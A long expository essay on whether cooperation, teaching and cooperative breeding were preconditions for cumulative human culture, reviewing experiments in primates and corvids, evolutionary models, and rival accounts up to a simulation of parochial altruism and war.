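Only skills of middling difficulty are worth teaching, because few tutors have mastered the hard ones and pupils will pick up the easy ones anyway. With these numbers, the range of skills worth teaching is very narrow. Fogarty and colleagues think this explains why animals that teach tend to teach just one thing. Meerkats, for example, teach pups how to deal with scorpions but not what to eat.

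The model doesn't include motives. An ant that slows down so that a follower can learn a route counts as a teacher. It presumably doesn't intend to be kind, so it isn't prosocial by Kopp and colleagues' definition. If r is zero, the left side is zero too and teaching can't spread, so a species could evolve teachers who never help a stranger.

When Fogarty and colleagues then let knowledge accumulate in their model, teaching evolved more readily, because tutors had valuable knowledge that their pupils would struggle to acquire in any other way. On this account, teaching is partly a result of cumulative culture. Caldwell and colleagues also find it more plausible that a simple form of cumulative culture came before teaching, because people can improve paper planes and baskets without teachers. They don't rule out that the two developed together, or that both came from a third ability, such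 as working out what other people know. They also mention the psychologist Heyes, who thinks people learn how to teach from one another, which would make teaching itself part of culture.

This matters for premise 2 because a cause has to come before its effect. If simple cumulative culture created the need for good teachers, teaching wasn't required at the start, though it may have been required for culture to develop further.

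### How knowledge can spread without goodwill

Even the later stages might not need much kindness, because self-interested individuals can pass on knowledge in several ways.

The simplest way for culture to accumulate without helping or sharing is for learners to watch people who would rather be left alone. Hoppitt et al. (2008) call what animals reveal without trying to teach "inadvertent social information". A hunter, for example, can hardly avoid showing companions how to hunt. Watching works for skills that people have to use in the open, but works badly for skills they can practise in private.

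Learners can also copy finished objects without meeting the maker. Reindl, Apperly and colleagues (2017), in *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, found that children aged four to six could copy a design produced by cumulative improvement this way. A learner can get as much information from an enemy's lost arrow as from a friend's. The difficult knots show the limits of this method, since a finished object can hide the steps that produced it.

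Where watching and copying fail, a learner can give a teacher something in return for lessons. Loverdo and Viciana modelled teaching as a market in which teachers gain from the exchange and don't need to be related to their pupils. They found that teaching can evolve this way when learners copy only those who worked the skill out for themselves, as they might in a fast-changing environment. A market still requires some cooperation, because a pupil could take the lesson and give nothing back, and a teacher could leave out the important part, but both sides can cooperate for purely selfish reasons.

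Learners who have nothing to trade might offer deference, such as praising an expert, running errands or taking the expert's side in quarrels, in return for being allowed to stay close. A chimpanzee's deference to a dominant male, by contrast, mostly keeps the weaker animal at a distance. An expert who benefits from having followers has a self-interested reason to let them watch, so a species could be both hierarchical and good at learning from its most skilled members.

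### What premise 2 can still claim

Tolerance comes closest to being necessary. Learners need access to other people or to the things they make, and when a finished object doesn't reveal the skill behind it, they need to be near someone who has that skill. That person only has to put up with them, and could do so for fear of losing followers as well as out of good nature.

Sharing information seems helpful for simple skills and may well be necessary for difficult ones. The evidence is decent, but it comes from laboratory tasks that last minutes or hours, and nobody has tested whether a society could build up advanced technology without teachers. Teachers might also teach only relatives or people who pay them.

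The case that accumulating culture requires sharing rewards is much weaker. It rests mostly on the gifts of stickers in the puzzle-box experiment, and lone children later managed without them. Sharing food may have mattered in other ways, such as by letting the young survive a long childhood of learning, but that question is part of the topic of cooperative breeding.

None of these experiments or models requires concern for others' welfare. Such concern may be a common reason why people teach, but knowledge would spread whatever their reason. Premise 2 therefore holds up best as a claim about open-ended technology, which probably did require people to let others near them and to explain difficult skills. A species whose members taught only their relatives for free and charged everyone else might also have met that requirement.

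## Cooperative breeding as a proposed precondition

Adults need a motive to let other people's children watch them work and to explain difficult skills to them. One influential proposal is that our ancestors acquired this motive by raising one another's babies. Cooperative breeding, in which individuals other than the parents regularly help raise the young, occurs in about 9% of bird species and perhaps 3% of mammal species, according to *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* (Hrdy and Burkart, 2020). Among primates, only humans, marmosets and tamarins do it on a large scale.

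A link between cooperative breeding and human intelligence could mean that such intelligence required cooperative breeding, that cooperative breeding helped, or only that the two appeared in the same lineage. If it was required, that strongly supports premise 2, because helpfulness would have come before cumulative culture. If the two only happened to appear together, human kindness to children doesn't show what culture requires.

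### From shared babies to shared goals

A marmoset mother usually has twins and conceives again almost at once, so she is soon nursing one litter while pregnant with the next. She needs help, and the father, older siblings and unrelated members of the group carry the infants and later feed them. Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik (2009) based their hypothesis in *Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution* on how this shared care seems to affect the animals' motives.

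An infant on somebody else's back is easy to overlook, so helpers have to check on it and offer food before it begs. Natural selection should therefore favour helpers who tolerate infants, notice what they need and like giving. Marmosets and tamarins behave this way. Helpers call the young over to share good food, and infants climb from one carrier to the next of their own accord, without being snatched. Groups don't appear to punish members who do less than their share, which suggests that members help willingly.

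These motives could improve an animal's performance at social tasks without making it cleverer. A monkey may be able to imitate a companion but won't get the chance if the companion attacks monkeys that stare at it. Burkart and colleagues cite a comparison of marmosets and tamarins with capuchins and squirrel monkeys, related monkeys that depend less on helpers. The cooperative breeders did better at learning from others, following gaze, communicating by voice and solving problems together, but not on tests of memory, patience and self-control. They were also no more likely to use tools or invent new behaviour.

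Burkart and colleagues think our ancestors already had minds like those of great apes when they took up cooperative breeding. Great apes understand something about causes, can plan ahead, and have some grasp of what others want and can see, but they use that grasp mainly to compete. Once such an animal also wants to help, it can use the same abilities to work out what others need. Generosity with food could then extend to information, which would make deliberate teaching possible. If it also extended to a wish to share thoughts and feelings, the result would be shared intentionality, which Tomasello regards as the foundation of language and cumulative culture. On this account, only the human line combined the intelligence found in chimpanzees with the motive to help found in marmosets.

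Burkart and colleagues add that the impulse to help has to extend to the whole population. Chimpanzees and capuchins mostly help relatives and close friends, whereas marmosets in experiments gave food as readily to unrelated animals as to kin. The need for such broad helpfulness is debatable, because people may also teach in return for payment or deference.

Hrdy, an anthropologist, has focused on the role of babies. A great ape mother holds her newborn almost constantly and may carry it for days after it dies. A human mother's commitment depends more on how much help she can expect, so a human baby has to win over its mother as well as other caregivers. Hrdy and Burkart suggest that this is one reason human newborns are so fat (10–14% body fat, compared with 3–4% in chimpanzees), since plumpness signals that a baby is worth raising. Babies who noticed what pleased people would have received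 more care and food, and this could have produced children who are interested in other people's thoughts from a very early age.

Marmosets provide some support for this. Their infants babble, which attracts adults but may also attract predators. In one experiment, researchers separated infant twins from their parents for 40 minutes a day during the first two months of life. Recordings of the parents answered one twin's calls reliably and the other's less consistently. Infants that received more reliable answers developed adult-sounding calls sooner. The experiment covers only one skill in one monkey species, and Hrdy and Burkart acknowledge that their account of ancient babies is speculative.

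### How much help human mothers get

There is good evidence that humans breed cooperatively. Across many present-day cultures, people other than the mother provide about half of a child's care after early infancy, according to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*. The figure includes fathers, so it overstates the care that comes from outside the parental couple. Hrdy and Burkart cite Courtney Meehan's research on the Aka, whose infants form attachments to an average of six people.

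Children also need a lot of food. *Living with own or husband's mother in the household* cites an estimate that a child uses up a surplus of 10–13 million calories by age 18, or roughly 1,500–2,000 a day. *Simulating the Evolution of the Human Family* describes fieldwork by Hill and Hurtado in South American hunter-gatherer societies, where a husband and wife could not feed themselves and their children without help. Among the Ache, illness, injury and bad luck made a hunter's supply of meat over any 90 days so uncertain that families had to share to keep young children alive.

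Human mothers have children close together. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues, 2025) reports that in nomadic hunter-gatherer groups without birth control, a child is about 3.3 years old when the next sibling is born. The older child is still years from feeding itself. Other great ape mothers, who get little help, don't have another baby until the last one is much closer to independence.

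These studies describe living people, so they can't show when the help began. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* describes why the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and her colleagues think it began with grandmothers. As rainfall in Africa became more seasonal, plants that store water and starch underground spread. Their roots and tubers are a dependable food for adults, but small children aren't strong enough to dig them up. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, mothers usually found enough food for their weaned children until a new baby arrived, and then grandmothers took over. If ancient grandmothers did the same, their daughters could have had the next baby sooner. Women who aged more slowly would have fed more grandchildren, so selection would have lengthened human life. Longer lives would in turn have allowed still shorter gaps between births.

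Another version of the grandmother hypothesis, in *Evolutionary stability and the rarity of grandmothering*, concerns why women stop having children so long before they die. A woman passes on half of her genes to a child and, on average, a quarter to a grandchild. If she gives up having more children to help raise grandchildren, she passes on more genes only if her help results in more than two extra grandchildren for each child she forgoes. Hawkes's account of longer lives avoids this demanding requirement if women came to live longer while their fertility kept ending at about the same age.

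The evidence for grandmothers' importance is mixed. In the simulations of *Grandmothering and cognitive resources are required for the emergence of menopause*, long life after menopause evolved only if grandparents could invest in their grandchildren. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, another simulation study, also gives older children a role. But *Demography of grandmothering*, a study of Agta foragers, notes that researchers have not consistently found better outcomes for mothers or grandchildren. *Living with own or husband's mother in the household* reports that women who lived with a mother or mother-in-law had fewer children. This doesn't necessarily mean that grandmothers reduce births, since couples might live with a parent because the parent needs care or because the couple is poor.

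For premise 2, the hypotheses differ mainly in how far generosity has to extend. Helping grandchildren is ordinary help for kin, which could evolve in a species indifferent to everyone else. Grandmothers might therefore have given children the food and time to learn without anybody acquiring a general wish to help. Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik's hypothesis requires that wider motive, so researchers have looked for it in other species.

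### An apparatus that feeds only others

The group service experiment tests whether animals will feed their companions when they get nothing in return. A sliding board outside the enclosure has a handle at one end and food at the other. An animal that pulls the handle brings the food within its groupmates' reach but is too far away to take any itself. If it lets go, the board slides back, so it has to hold on until another animal has taken the food. The whole group is present, and any member may pull or eat. The researchers also run sessions without food, or with a barrier in front of it, because an animal that pulls just as often in these sessions may simply like pulling. *The roots of human altruism* describes a version for children, with the apparatus in a transparent box.

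Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Human Hyper-Cooperation*, ran this experiment with 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans. The best predictor of how much food a group delivered was how much care infants of that species get from anyone other than their mothers. Pair bonds and social tolerance were weaker predictors. Humans fitted the pattern, so they concluded that cooperative breeding is the simplest explanation of human generosity. They also claimed that unprompted generosity arises whenever selection favours cooperative breeding.

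The chimpanzees in this study delivered food in 12% of the trials in the last two sessions. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* describes the first group service experiment on bonobos, with 13 animals at a Belgian zoo. They delivered 8 grape halves in 350 trials, or about 2%, and all eight came from three youngsters aged five to seven. The bonobos pulled the handle in 29% of the trials but nearly always let go before anyone could take the grape. Bonobos have a reputation for tolerance, and the rival hypothesis that selection against aggression made animals generous predicted a high score for them. Their low score therefore supports the cooperative breeding hypothesis, although the study tested only one group and couldn't include the sessions in which a barrier blocks the food. The researchers also suggest that the adults may have disliked seeing a companion get more than they did.

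Primates are a limited test, because the cooperative breeders other than humans were all marmosets and tamarins. Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020), in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, tried the experiment on 72 birds from the crow family. A bird that landed on a perch tipped a seesaw and brought food within reach of the others, and it had to stay there until one of them took it. These are the percentages of the food that each group delivered, counting only deliveries by birds that landed significantly more often when others could benefit:

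| Species | Breeds cooperatively? | Nests in colonies? | Food delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | Yes | 98% and 64% (two groups) |
| Carrion crow | Yes, in some populations | No | 57% |
| Jackdaw | No | Yes | 33% |
| Rook | No | Yes | 2% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | No | 70% and 0% (two groups) |
| Raven | No | No | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | No | No | 16% |
| Siberian jay | No | No | 0% and 0% (two groups) |

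Overall, birds from the cooperatively breeding species landed on the perch more often. But when Horn and colleagues analysed the sexes separately, cooperative breeding made a difference only among females, and colonial nesting only among males. The result for females was fragile, holding in only two of eight repeat analyses that each left out a different species. The sample also included just two cooperatively breeding species, one of which nests in colonies too. Horn and colleagues suspect that both ways of life favour generosity because they require birds to tolerate others near the nest.

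Results from two groups of New Caledonian crows give reason for caution about the primate results. One group delivered 70% of the food, with a juvenile making 95% of the deliveries, while the other, which had only two birds, delivered none. A single young animal can therefore largely determine a group's score, as the young bonobos also did. According to *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014_The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, 11 of the 15 primate species in the 2014 study were represented by one group each. For those species, it is impossible to tell how much of the score reflects the species and how much the particular animals.

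Other experiments have also produced exceptions to the rule that cooperative breeders are generous and other animals aren't. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* lists studies in which meerkats and cotton-top tamarins, which breed cooperatively, failed to help. It also lists studies in which long-tailed macaques, capuchins and chimpanzees, which don't breed cooperatively, gave food to others or helped them. The tasks differ widely, and some of these animals may help only when a companion shows a need. Even so, the claim that cooperative breeding always produces unprompted generosity is too strong. The evidence fits a looser association, which rests on few independent cases.

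### The dispute over what helping does to minds

Thornton and McAuliffe criticised the hypothesis in 2015, and Burkart and van Schaik replied the following year. Thornton, McAuliffe and four other biologists and anthropologists responded in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* (2016). By then, both sides agreed that there is little evidence that looking after other parents' young is especially demanding mentally. Parents in many species already respond to the smells, sounds and hormones that prompt care, and helpers can use the same mechanisms.

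Burkart and van Schaik therefore defended a more modest account, in which cooperative breeding removes obstacles. Tolerant companions let an animal use abilities it already has, and helpers provide energy that a species may eventually spend on larger brains. Thornton and colleagues replied that removing an obstacle doesn't determine what happens next, because a species with energy to spare could instead have more offspring, grow bigger or live longer. Marmosets and tamarins have the highest reproductive output of any primates, and their brains are small for their bodies.

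This objection seems right if cooperative breeding has to explain large brains by itself, but it is weaker if something else made larger brains useful. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation, accumulated knowledge makes them useful because animals that know more have more offspring. Cooperative breeding could then have been how our ancestors supported the larger brains that culture had made useful. But it would only have allowed brains to grow, and its effects on a species would depend on what else that species could gain from learning.

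Meerkats breed cooperatively and teach their pups to handle scorpions. Banded mongooses also breed cooperatively, but they mostly eat slow or motionless prey, and nobody has found good evidence that they teach. Thornton and colleagues conclude that helpers may make teaching less demanding but that, as in Fogarty's model, it still has to be worth the effort.

They also dispute the claim that cooperative breeders learn more from one another. In the review on which Burkart and van Schaik relied, captive marmosets and tamarins did not differ detectably from capuchins in social learning, and researchers have reported less social learning in wild marmosets and tamarins than in wild capuchins. These findings are a problem for the argument that tolerance leads to more social learning, which predicts that capuchins, which are not cooperative breeders, should learn less. A broad survey of possible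 cases of teaching also found no clear bias toward cooperative breeders.

The evidence of generosity is more mixed. Thornton and colleagues point out that the experiments mostly measure unrequested gifts between adults, which wild marmosets and tamarins hardly ever make. In the wild, food passes almost entirely to the young, usually after they beg and often despite the owner's resistance. Adults that get food from other adults are mostly dominant females who steal it. By contrast, *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* describes captive groups whose members may share up to 80% of the food they obtain in tests, often unprompted. Marmosets seem to be generous to infants, but their generosity to other adults remains in doubt. Burkart herself found that marmoset groups with more female helpers were less generous and less tolerant, which is unexpected if having helpers makes a group more generous.

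Marmosets and tamarins may also be misleading because they belong to one family. Cooperative breeding probably evolved only once among their ancestors, so another of the family's traits could account for their generosity. Planer (2023), in *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality*, mentions two such traits. Members of a group are usually very close relatives, and individuals carry some of their twins' cells. Neither was true of our ancestors' groups. A marmoset group also typically has one breeding pair, which fits poorly with the low reproductive skew that Muthukrishna and colleagues associate with cooperative breeding.

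Burkart and van Schaik raised the possibility that the hypothesis applies only to primates. Thornton and colleagues respond, "If it just applies to primates, why doesn't it work in primates?" Their objection is reasonable for brain size, since care by others goes with larger brains in some groups of mammals but not among primates. Lack of time doesn't explain this well, because the ancestors of marmosets and tamarins separated from their independently breeding relatives some 20–22 million years ago, over three times as long ago as humans and chimpanzees separated. Later results from the crow family tentatively extend the claim about generosity beyond primates.

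### Whether babies or foragers came first

In *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello and González-Cabrera tried to combine cooperative breeding with the theory that shared goals evolved for hunting and gathering together. They suggested that the urge to share feelings and attention first evolved in babies because it won them more care, and that adults later used the same skills to find food together. Planer, a philosopher, thinks this order can't be right, for reasons that also apply to Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik's account.

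One problem is that sharing attention requires each person to be aware that the other is aware of them, as well as looking at the same object and wanting company. Planer describes an experiment in which 18-month-olds asked an adult for a toy, such as a cow. The adult handed over the cow but talked as if the child had asked for a horse. Many children repeated their request even though they had what they wanted, but they didn't do this when the adult understood and refused. They seemed to care about what the adult thought they wanted. There is little or no evidence that apes can track other minds in this way. If they can't, adding a motive to help to an ape's mind would not be enough to produce shared intentionality.

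The other problem is that a baby that shares attention gets more care only if adults feel closer to it as a result, and Planer sees no reason why adults would have reacted this way before anybody was sharing attention. He thinks the reaction makes much more sense in adults who already worked together, because paying attention to the same things makes a partner easier to predict.

Planer therefore proposes the reverse order. Adults who foraged together first developed ways to coordinate their plans, and selection then improved the abilities involved. Once mothers depended on helpers, selection favoured children who developed these abilities earlier in life, because such children attracted more care. Planer asks why babies would attract care in such a demanding way when they could have been cuter or fatter instead. He answers that sharing attention also helps a baby learn, which being plump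 does not.

Planer's account is also a reconstruction, and he offers no fossils or experiments that could date the steps. Its strength is that it doesn't assume babies exploited a reaction that adults had no reason to have. If he is right, cooperation still mattered, but it began among adults who needed each other to get food and who could have been quite selfish. Cooperative breeding would have made children better learners without creating the ability to share goals.

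### Necessary, helpful or incidental

The best argument that cooperative breeding was necessary concerns birth rates. Primates with larger brains grow up more slowly, start breeding later and leave longer gaps between births. Burkart and colleagues (2025) report an estimate that a primate species without helpers would reproduce too slowly to survive if its brain were larger than about 665 cubic centimetres. Female gorillas have brains of about 434 cubic centimetres, and women about 1,213. Our ancestors must have had some way to reproduce faster, and in primates that get more help with infant care, mothers nurse for less time and have more young.

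Burkart and colleagues consider other ways the process could have started. They reject upright walking because it came millions of years before babies' brains began to grow in the modern human pattern. They think better food could have supplied energy, but a mother with a helpless baby could hardly have hunted for it, and energy alone wouldn't have solved the problem of slow reproduction. They also argue against the theory that humans evolved to be born early so that their brains would get a head start on learning. They cite a study of 1.2 million Danish children, in which those born prematurely got lower grades at school even after the researchers allowed for illness and family background. This is weak evidence, since premature babies arrive before their bodies are ready, and an earlier birth that evolved gradually might have done no harm.

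Cooperative foraging is harder to rule out as the starting point. Burkart and colleagues admit that it is difficult to tell whether adults first depended on each other for food or for child care. They favour child care partly because adult primates share more readily in species that share infant care, an argument that relies on the disputed group service results. They also cite fossil teeth, which suggest that *Homo erectus* had extensive help with child care before the largest human brains evolved, and that even earlier ancestors weaned their young sooner than expected. Teeth may show when a child stopped nursing, but not who fed it afterwards.

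If the estimated limit of 665 cubic centimetres is roughly right, a primate probably needed help with its young to evolve a brain the size of ours. But the estimate comes from living primates, all well below the limit except humans, who are far above it. An animal that grew faster or had larger litters might face a different limit. The argument is also about brain size, so it applies to cumulative culture only if such culture needs brains as large as ours. And the help could come from close relatives, so it needn't involve the general goodwill that Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik had in mind.

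The claim that cooperative breeding helped is easier to accept. Planer rejects much of the rest of the hypothesis, but thinks that cooperative breeding gave children more time to learn and more tolerant adults to learn from, and that this was probably a crucial step toward cumulative culture. A young chimpanzee learns its harder skills mostly from its mother, so access to several other adults would have been a real change. The weak record of social learning in wild marmosets suggests that such access isn't enough on its own, but access may matter more to animals that have more to learn.

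Cooperative breeding and human intelligence may still have developed together because both were responses to the same conditions. Unpredictable food supplies favour cooperative breeding in birds and mammals, and early members of our genus lived on dry savannas where food varied greatly with the seasons. Those conditions could also have rewarded people who hunted together and learned from one another, even without shared childcare. Comparisons with other species would normally help to separate these explanations, but humans are the only primates that combine cooperative breeding with very large brains.

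## Other explanations of human cooperation and its limits

Besides cooperative breeding, researchers have proposed at least four explanations of why humans cooperate so much. They disagree about whether cooperation came before cumulative culture or grew out of it, and about whom people evolved to help. A species could become very good at cooperating with family, partners or neighbours and still be indifferent or hostile to everyone else.

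### Needing a partner to eat

*Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) argues that human kindness began among people who could not feed themselves alone. It describes early foraging as a Stag Hunt, a situation from game theory in which two hunters are each chasing hares. Together they could catch a stag, which is worth far more, but each has to give up the hares first and goes hungry if the other doesn't come. Neither can leave all the work to the other, because it takes both of them to catch the stag.

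People in this position have a selfish reason to keep their partners alive. Helping pays when

sB > C

where B is the benefit to the person helped, C is the cost to the helper, and s is the helper's stake in that person. Biologists use the same rule for relatives, with relatedness in place of s. If help would give a partner two more surviving children and the helper's stake is 0.3, helping pays as long as it costs the helper less than 0.6 children. The partner doesn't have to return the favour. Going on the next hunt is enough, and the partner wants to do that anyway.

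The best evidence comes from experiments in which two individuals had to pull a rope together to bring in a platform of food. Pairs of chimpanzees often succeeded when the food lay in two piles. When it lay in one pile, the dominant animal often took everything, and the other gradually stopped cooperating. Three-year-old children cooperated in both cases. In another study, children shared more equally after working together than after working separately side by side, while chimpanzees rarely let a companion take food, whether or not the companion had helped.

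Modern hunter-gatherers often don't depend on partners in this way, which weakens the account. Tomasello and colleagues reply that bows and spear-throwers now let one person do what used to take several. That is plausible, but if so, nobody can observe the way of life that supposedly made people kind.

This account is the most favourable to premise 2 on the question of order. Tomasello and colleagues suggest that groups began scavenging large carcasses about two million years ago and perhaps began hunting together by 800,000 years ago, before most of the technology that distinguishes humans. They think cooperative breeding helped to make people tolerant, but not that it taught them to coordinate. The resulting kindness has a clear limit, though, because helping never gives the helper a net benefit if s is zero.

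### Selection against bullies

The anthropologists Brian Hare and Richard Wrangham emphasise temperament. Their self-domestication hypothesis compares humans with dogs and other domestic animals. People who tamed wolves kept the ones least likely to bite, and Hare and Wrangham think natural selection similarly favoured less aggressive people among our ancestors. Wrangham thinks members of a group joined forces to kill violent men or drive them out, and that this reduced hot-tempered aggression but not planned aggression.

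Some animal evidence fits this, such as dogs' advantage over chimpanzees on social tasks. Chimpanzee pairs that tolerated each other around food were much more likely to succeed at the rope task and share the reward, and bonobos, which are less aggressive than chimpanzees, cooperated better when one animal could have kept the food for itself. But adult bonobos never fed their companions in the group service experiment, and *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Townsend, Ferraro et al., 2023) notes that bonobos seem to use tools less than chimpanzees. A gentler temperament may help animals learn from one another without making them generous or inventive.

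It is unclear whether the change in temperament came before culture. In *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, Richerson, Baldini and colleagues discuss a related idea of Herbert Simon's about docility, the readiness to accept a group's rules. Docile people could join larger groups and so learn better technology. Their groups could then develop more demanding rules, which would favour even more docile people, making docility both a cause and a product of culture.

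Genetics could help to settle whether docility or sophisticated culture came first. Richerson and colleagues argue that if selection favoured genes for docility long before there is evidence of sophisticated culture, culture probably didn't cause that selection. If selection favoured them within the last 150,000 years, culture might have caused it. But researchers would have to know which genes affect docility. When Richerson and colleagues wrote in 2016, they had no confirmed example of culture changing a gene for behaviour. Their best examples concerned food and disease, such as the genes that let adults in dairying societies digest milk.

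### Competition between cultures

Richerson and colleagues themselves defend cultural group selection, in which groups with different customs compete and the customs of the more successful groups spread. This can happen in three ways:

- A group with useful customs grows, splits or conquers its neighbours.
- People in struggling groups copy groups that are doing better.
- People leave badly run groups and join better ones.

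A similar process acting on genes would be much weaker, because people who move between groups make the groups genetically more alike. Customs can survive this movement because newcomers tend to copy the majority and may be punished if they don't.

The spread of languages provides some evidence for cultural group selection. The Bantu, Austronesian and Indo-European language families seem to have expanded with farming and the social organisation that accompanied it, often at the expense of hunter-gatherers. In one study, a society's political complexity was the best predictor of the area over which its language was spoken. But successful groups have advantages besides their customs, and a correlation on this scale can't separate the effects of customs from those of the other advantages. Barclay and Krupp (2016), in *The burden of proof for a cultural group selection account*, accept that cultural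 group selection is plausible but argue that Richerson and colleagues haven't shown it to be the cause of any particular trait.

In this account, much of human cooperation comes from culture. Simple shared rules came first. People who broke them had trouble finding mates or suffered punishment, so over many generations selection favoured those who felt shame, loyalty and sympathy. Because culture changes faster than genes, Richerson and colleagues expect that genetic changes usually followed cultural ones.

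But this doesn't explain how our ancestors came to have shared rules. In *The cooperative breeding perspective helps in pinning down when uniquely human evolutionary processes are necessary*, Burkart and van Schaik (2016) object that cultural group selection explains recent changes in human societies better than it explains why our ancestors became so cooperative when other great apes did not. Their own explanation is cooperative breeding, but the early rise in cooperation needs explaining even if they are wrong about that.

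### Camps that exchange members

Migliano and Vinicius think the crucial change was in how groups connected. Hunter-gatherer households form camps, and families keep moving between camps within larger networks. A couple may live with the husband's relatives or the wife's, so no set of male relatives dominates a camp, and many of its members are unrelated. Some friendships cover long distances. The Ju/wa of the Kalahari keep up to 15 exchange partners, some 100 miles away, and get about 70% of their possessions through exchange.

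Networks like these can hold more knowledge than any of their members. In one BaYaka population in Congo, people collectively knew 32 medicinal plants, but no individual knew them all. Clusters of close-knit households can develop different techniques, and friendships between camps can let people combine them. In simulations of cultural change on the real networks of hunter-gatherers, the observed amount of contact within and between camps considerably accelerated major innovations.

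Migliano and Vinicius therefore argue, contrary to the usual view, that the new social life came first, and that teaching and the ability to share goals evolved because they helped people use culture within it. Specialisation then left people unable to manage without each other. So cooperation between families helped cause cumulative culture, which in turn led to some of the later cooperation.

Archaeologists have found hints that such networks are old. People carried obsidian, a volcanic glass used for tools, across 160 kilometres, perhaps by 320,000 years ago. Ancient DNA shows that some European hunter-gatherers were living in groups with few close relatives about 34,000 years ago. Still, most of the detail about these networks comes from a few living peoples, whose way of life may differ from that of early humans.

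Townsend and colleagues describe the relationship between cooperation and culture as a loop. They suggest that our ancestors first drew together for protection from predators when they began spending more time on the ground. Greater tolerance then let information move between groups, and the value of that information favoured more cooperation. Chimpanzee communities are so hostile to outsiders that new habits have little chance to spread between them, except when young females carry a habit with them to a new community. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that there may never be direct evidence for many steps in the loop.

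If something like this loop is right, calling cooperation a precondition of cumulative culture is too strong. The loop needed something to start it, but a little tolerance and a few reasons to stay together could have been enough. Much of what people now mean by human cooperation, including fairness to strangers and obedience to shared rules, may have developed along with the knowledge. Premise 2 can therefore include more cooperation if partners already depended on one another for food, and less if cooperation came mostly from cultural competition.

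### Reputation, reciprocity and punishment

All of these accounts have to explain what stops people from accepting help and giving none. In direct reciprocity, people help those who will help them in return. In indirect reciprocity, they help because others will hear of it and treat them better. Tomasello and colleagues put more weight on the choice of partners. If people can only eat by working with others, a person known to be lazy or greedy may find no one to hunt with. Chimpanzees also prefer partners they have succeeded with before, but at Taï in Ivory Coast, 83% of chimpanzees that only watched a hunt for monkeys still got some meat. Researchers have found no sign that apes worry about their own reputations.

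Reputation works less well in large groups, where each person matters less and news about individuals is harder to get. Tomasello and colleagues think groups then turned their judgements of particular partners into general rules. Someone still has to enforce the rules, and each person would rather leave that to somebody else. Enforcement is easier if many people punish together, since each then risks little. People can also avoid those who never punish, and lose almost nothing by doing so. When most people are willing to punish, few break the rules, so punishers seldom have to act.

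Punishment can make people cooperate, but Richerson and colleagues say that it can stabilise essentially any norm, whatever its effects. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, likewise describes the theory as one in which reward and punishment can maintain any group behaviour and competition between groups then selects among those behaviours. Tomasello and colleagues argue, more optimistically, that rules grew out of existing preferences for good partners, so they must have encouraged helping from the start. Even if that is true, a rule that helped the group could have encouraged raids on its neighbours.

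None of these mechanisms gives anyone a reason to be kind to a stranger they will never meet again and whose friends they will never meet. Yet people give money to strangers in experiments. One explanation is that our instincts evolved in small groups, where almost anyone might turn up again, and we still respond to strangers as if they might. Another is that some societies teach generosity to strangers. If either is right, such kindness is a side effect or a local custom, and a species could go through the same history without developing it.

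### How generosity and war could evolve together

In biology, altruists help members of their group to their own detriment. Charles Darwin thought that a tribe with many members willing to make sacrifices for each other would defeat other tribes. Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated this idea in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, but they let hostility toward other groups evolve too instead of assuming that groups fight.

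Each simulated person inherits two traits, which make them either altruistic or selfish and either hostile to other groups or tolerant of them. Altruists contribute to something that benefits the whole group, such as shared food or information. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, but the group of 26 shares this equally, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. Tolerant people gain up to 0.026 from peaceful dealings with another group, while hostile people gain nothing. Only hostile altruists fight, because the others are unwilling either to risk their lives for the group or to attack outsiders. So within a group, tolerant and selfish people do best.

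In each generation, groups meet in pairs. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of the other are fighters, and that everyone else is tolerant. The steps are as follows:

1. The meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − (0.4 × 0.6), or 76%. The numbers in brackets are the tolerant share of each group.
2. If it is hostile, a war follows with a probability equal to the difference between the shares of fighters, or 20%. Evenly matched groups avoid fighting.
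3. The stronger group wins 60% of such wars, and the rest are draws. Either way, 14% of the fighters on both sides die.
4. If the stronger group wins, half of the weaker group's remaining members also die. This proportion is 2.5 times the difference in the shares of fighters. The winners' children take the places of the dead.

Everyone then has children in proportion to how well they have done, and a quarter of each group moves elsewhere. The program description, *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, specifies 20 groups and 50,000 generations, with everyone tolerant and selfish at the start.

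The population spent most of its time near one of two states:

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | about 15% | about 85% |
| People hostile to outsiders | about 15% | about 85% |
| People who are both | 4% | two-thirds |
| Meetings between groups that turn hostile | 24% | three-quarters |

Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders could spread alone, because altruists without hostility win no wars and hostile people without altruism won't fight. Even in the warlike state, a typical fighter would have more children by becoming selfish or tolerant. Fighters persist because wars mostly take place between groups with many fighters and groups with few, so the children who replace the losers tend to come from groups with many fighters. The change from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

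The warlike state in Choi and Bowles's simulation didn't require an implausible amount of killing. War killed 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of one estimate from archaeology and studies of living peoples. But larger groups and more movement between groups make fighters rarer, because both make groups more alike. Choi and Bowles also say there is no evidence that the genes in their simulation exist.

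The simulation is weak evidence that generosity requires war. To isolate the effect of war, Choi and Bowles kept group sizes fixed and left out the possibility that generous groups prosper and send out more emigrants. Conquest is therefore the only way for altruists' groups to spread, so it is unsurprising that the simulation has no lasting state in which most people are peaceful and generous. It does show that generosity within groups and hostility between them can support each other, and that an altruist need not wish everyone well.

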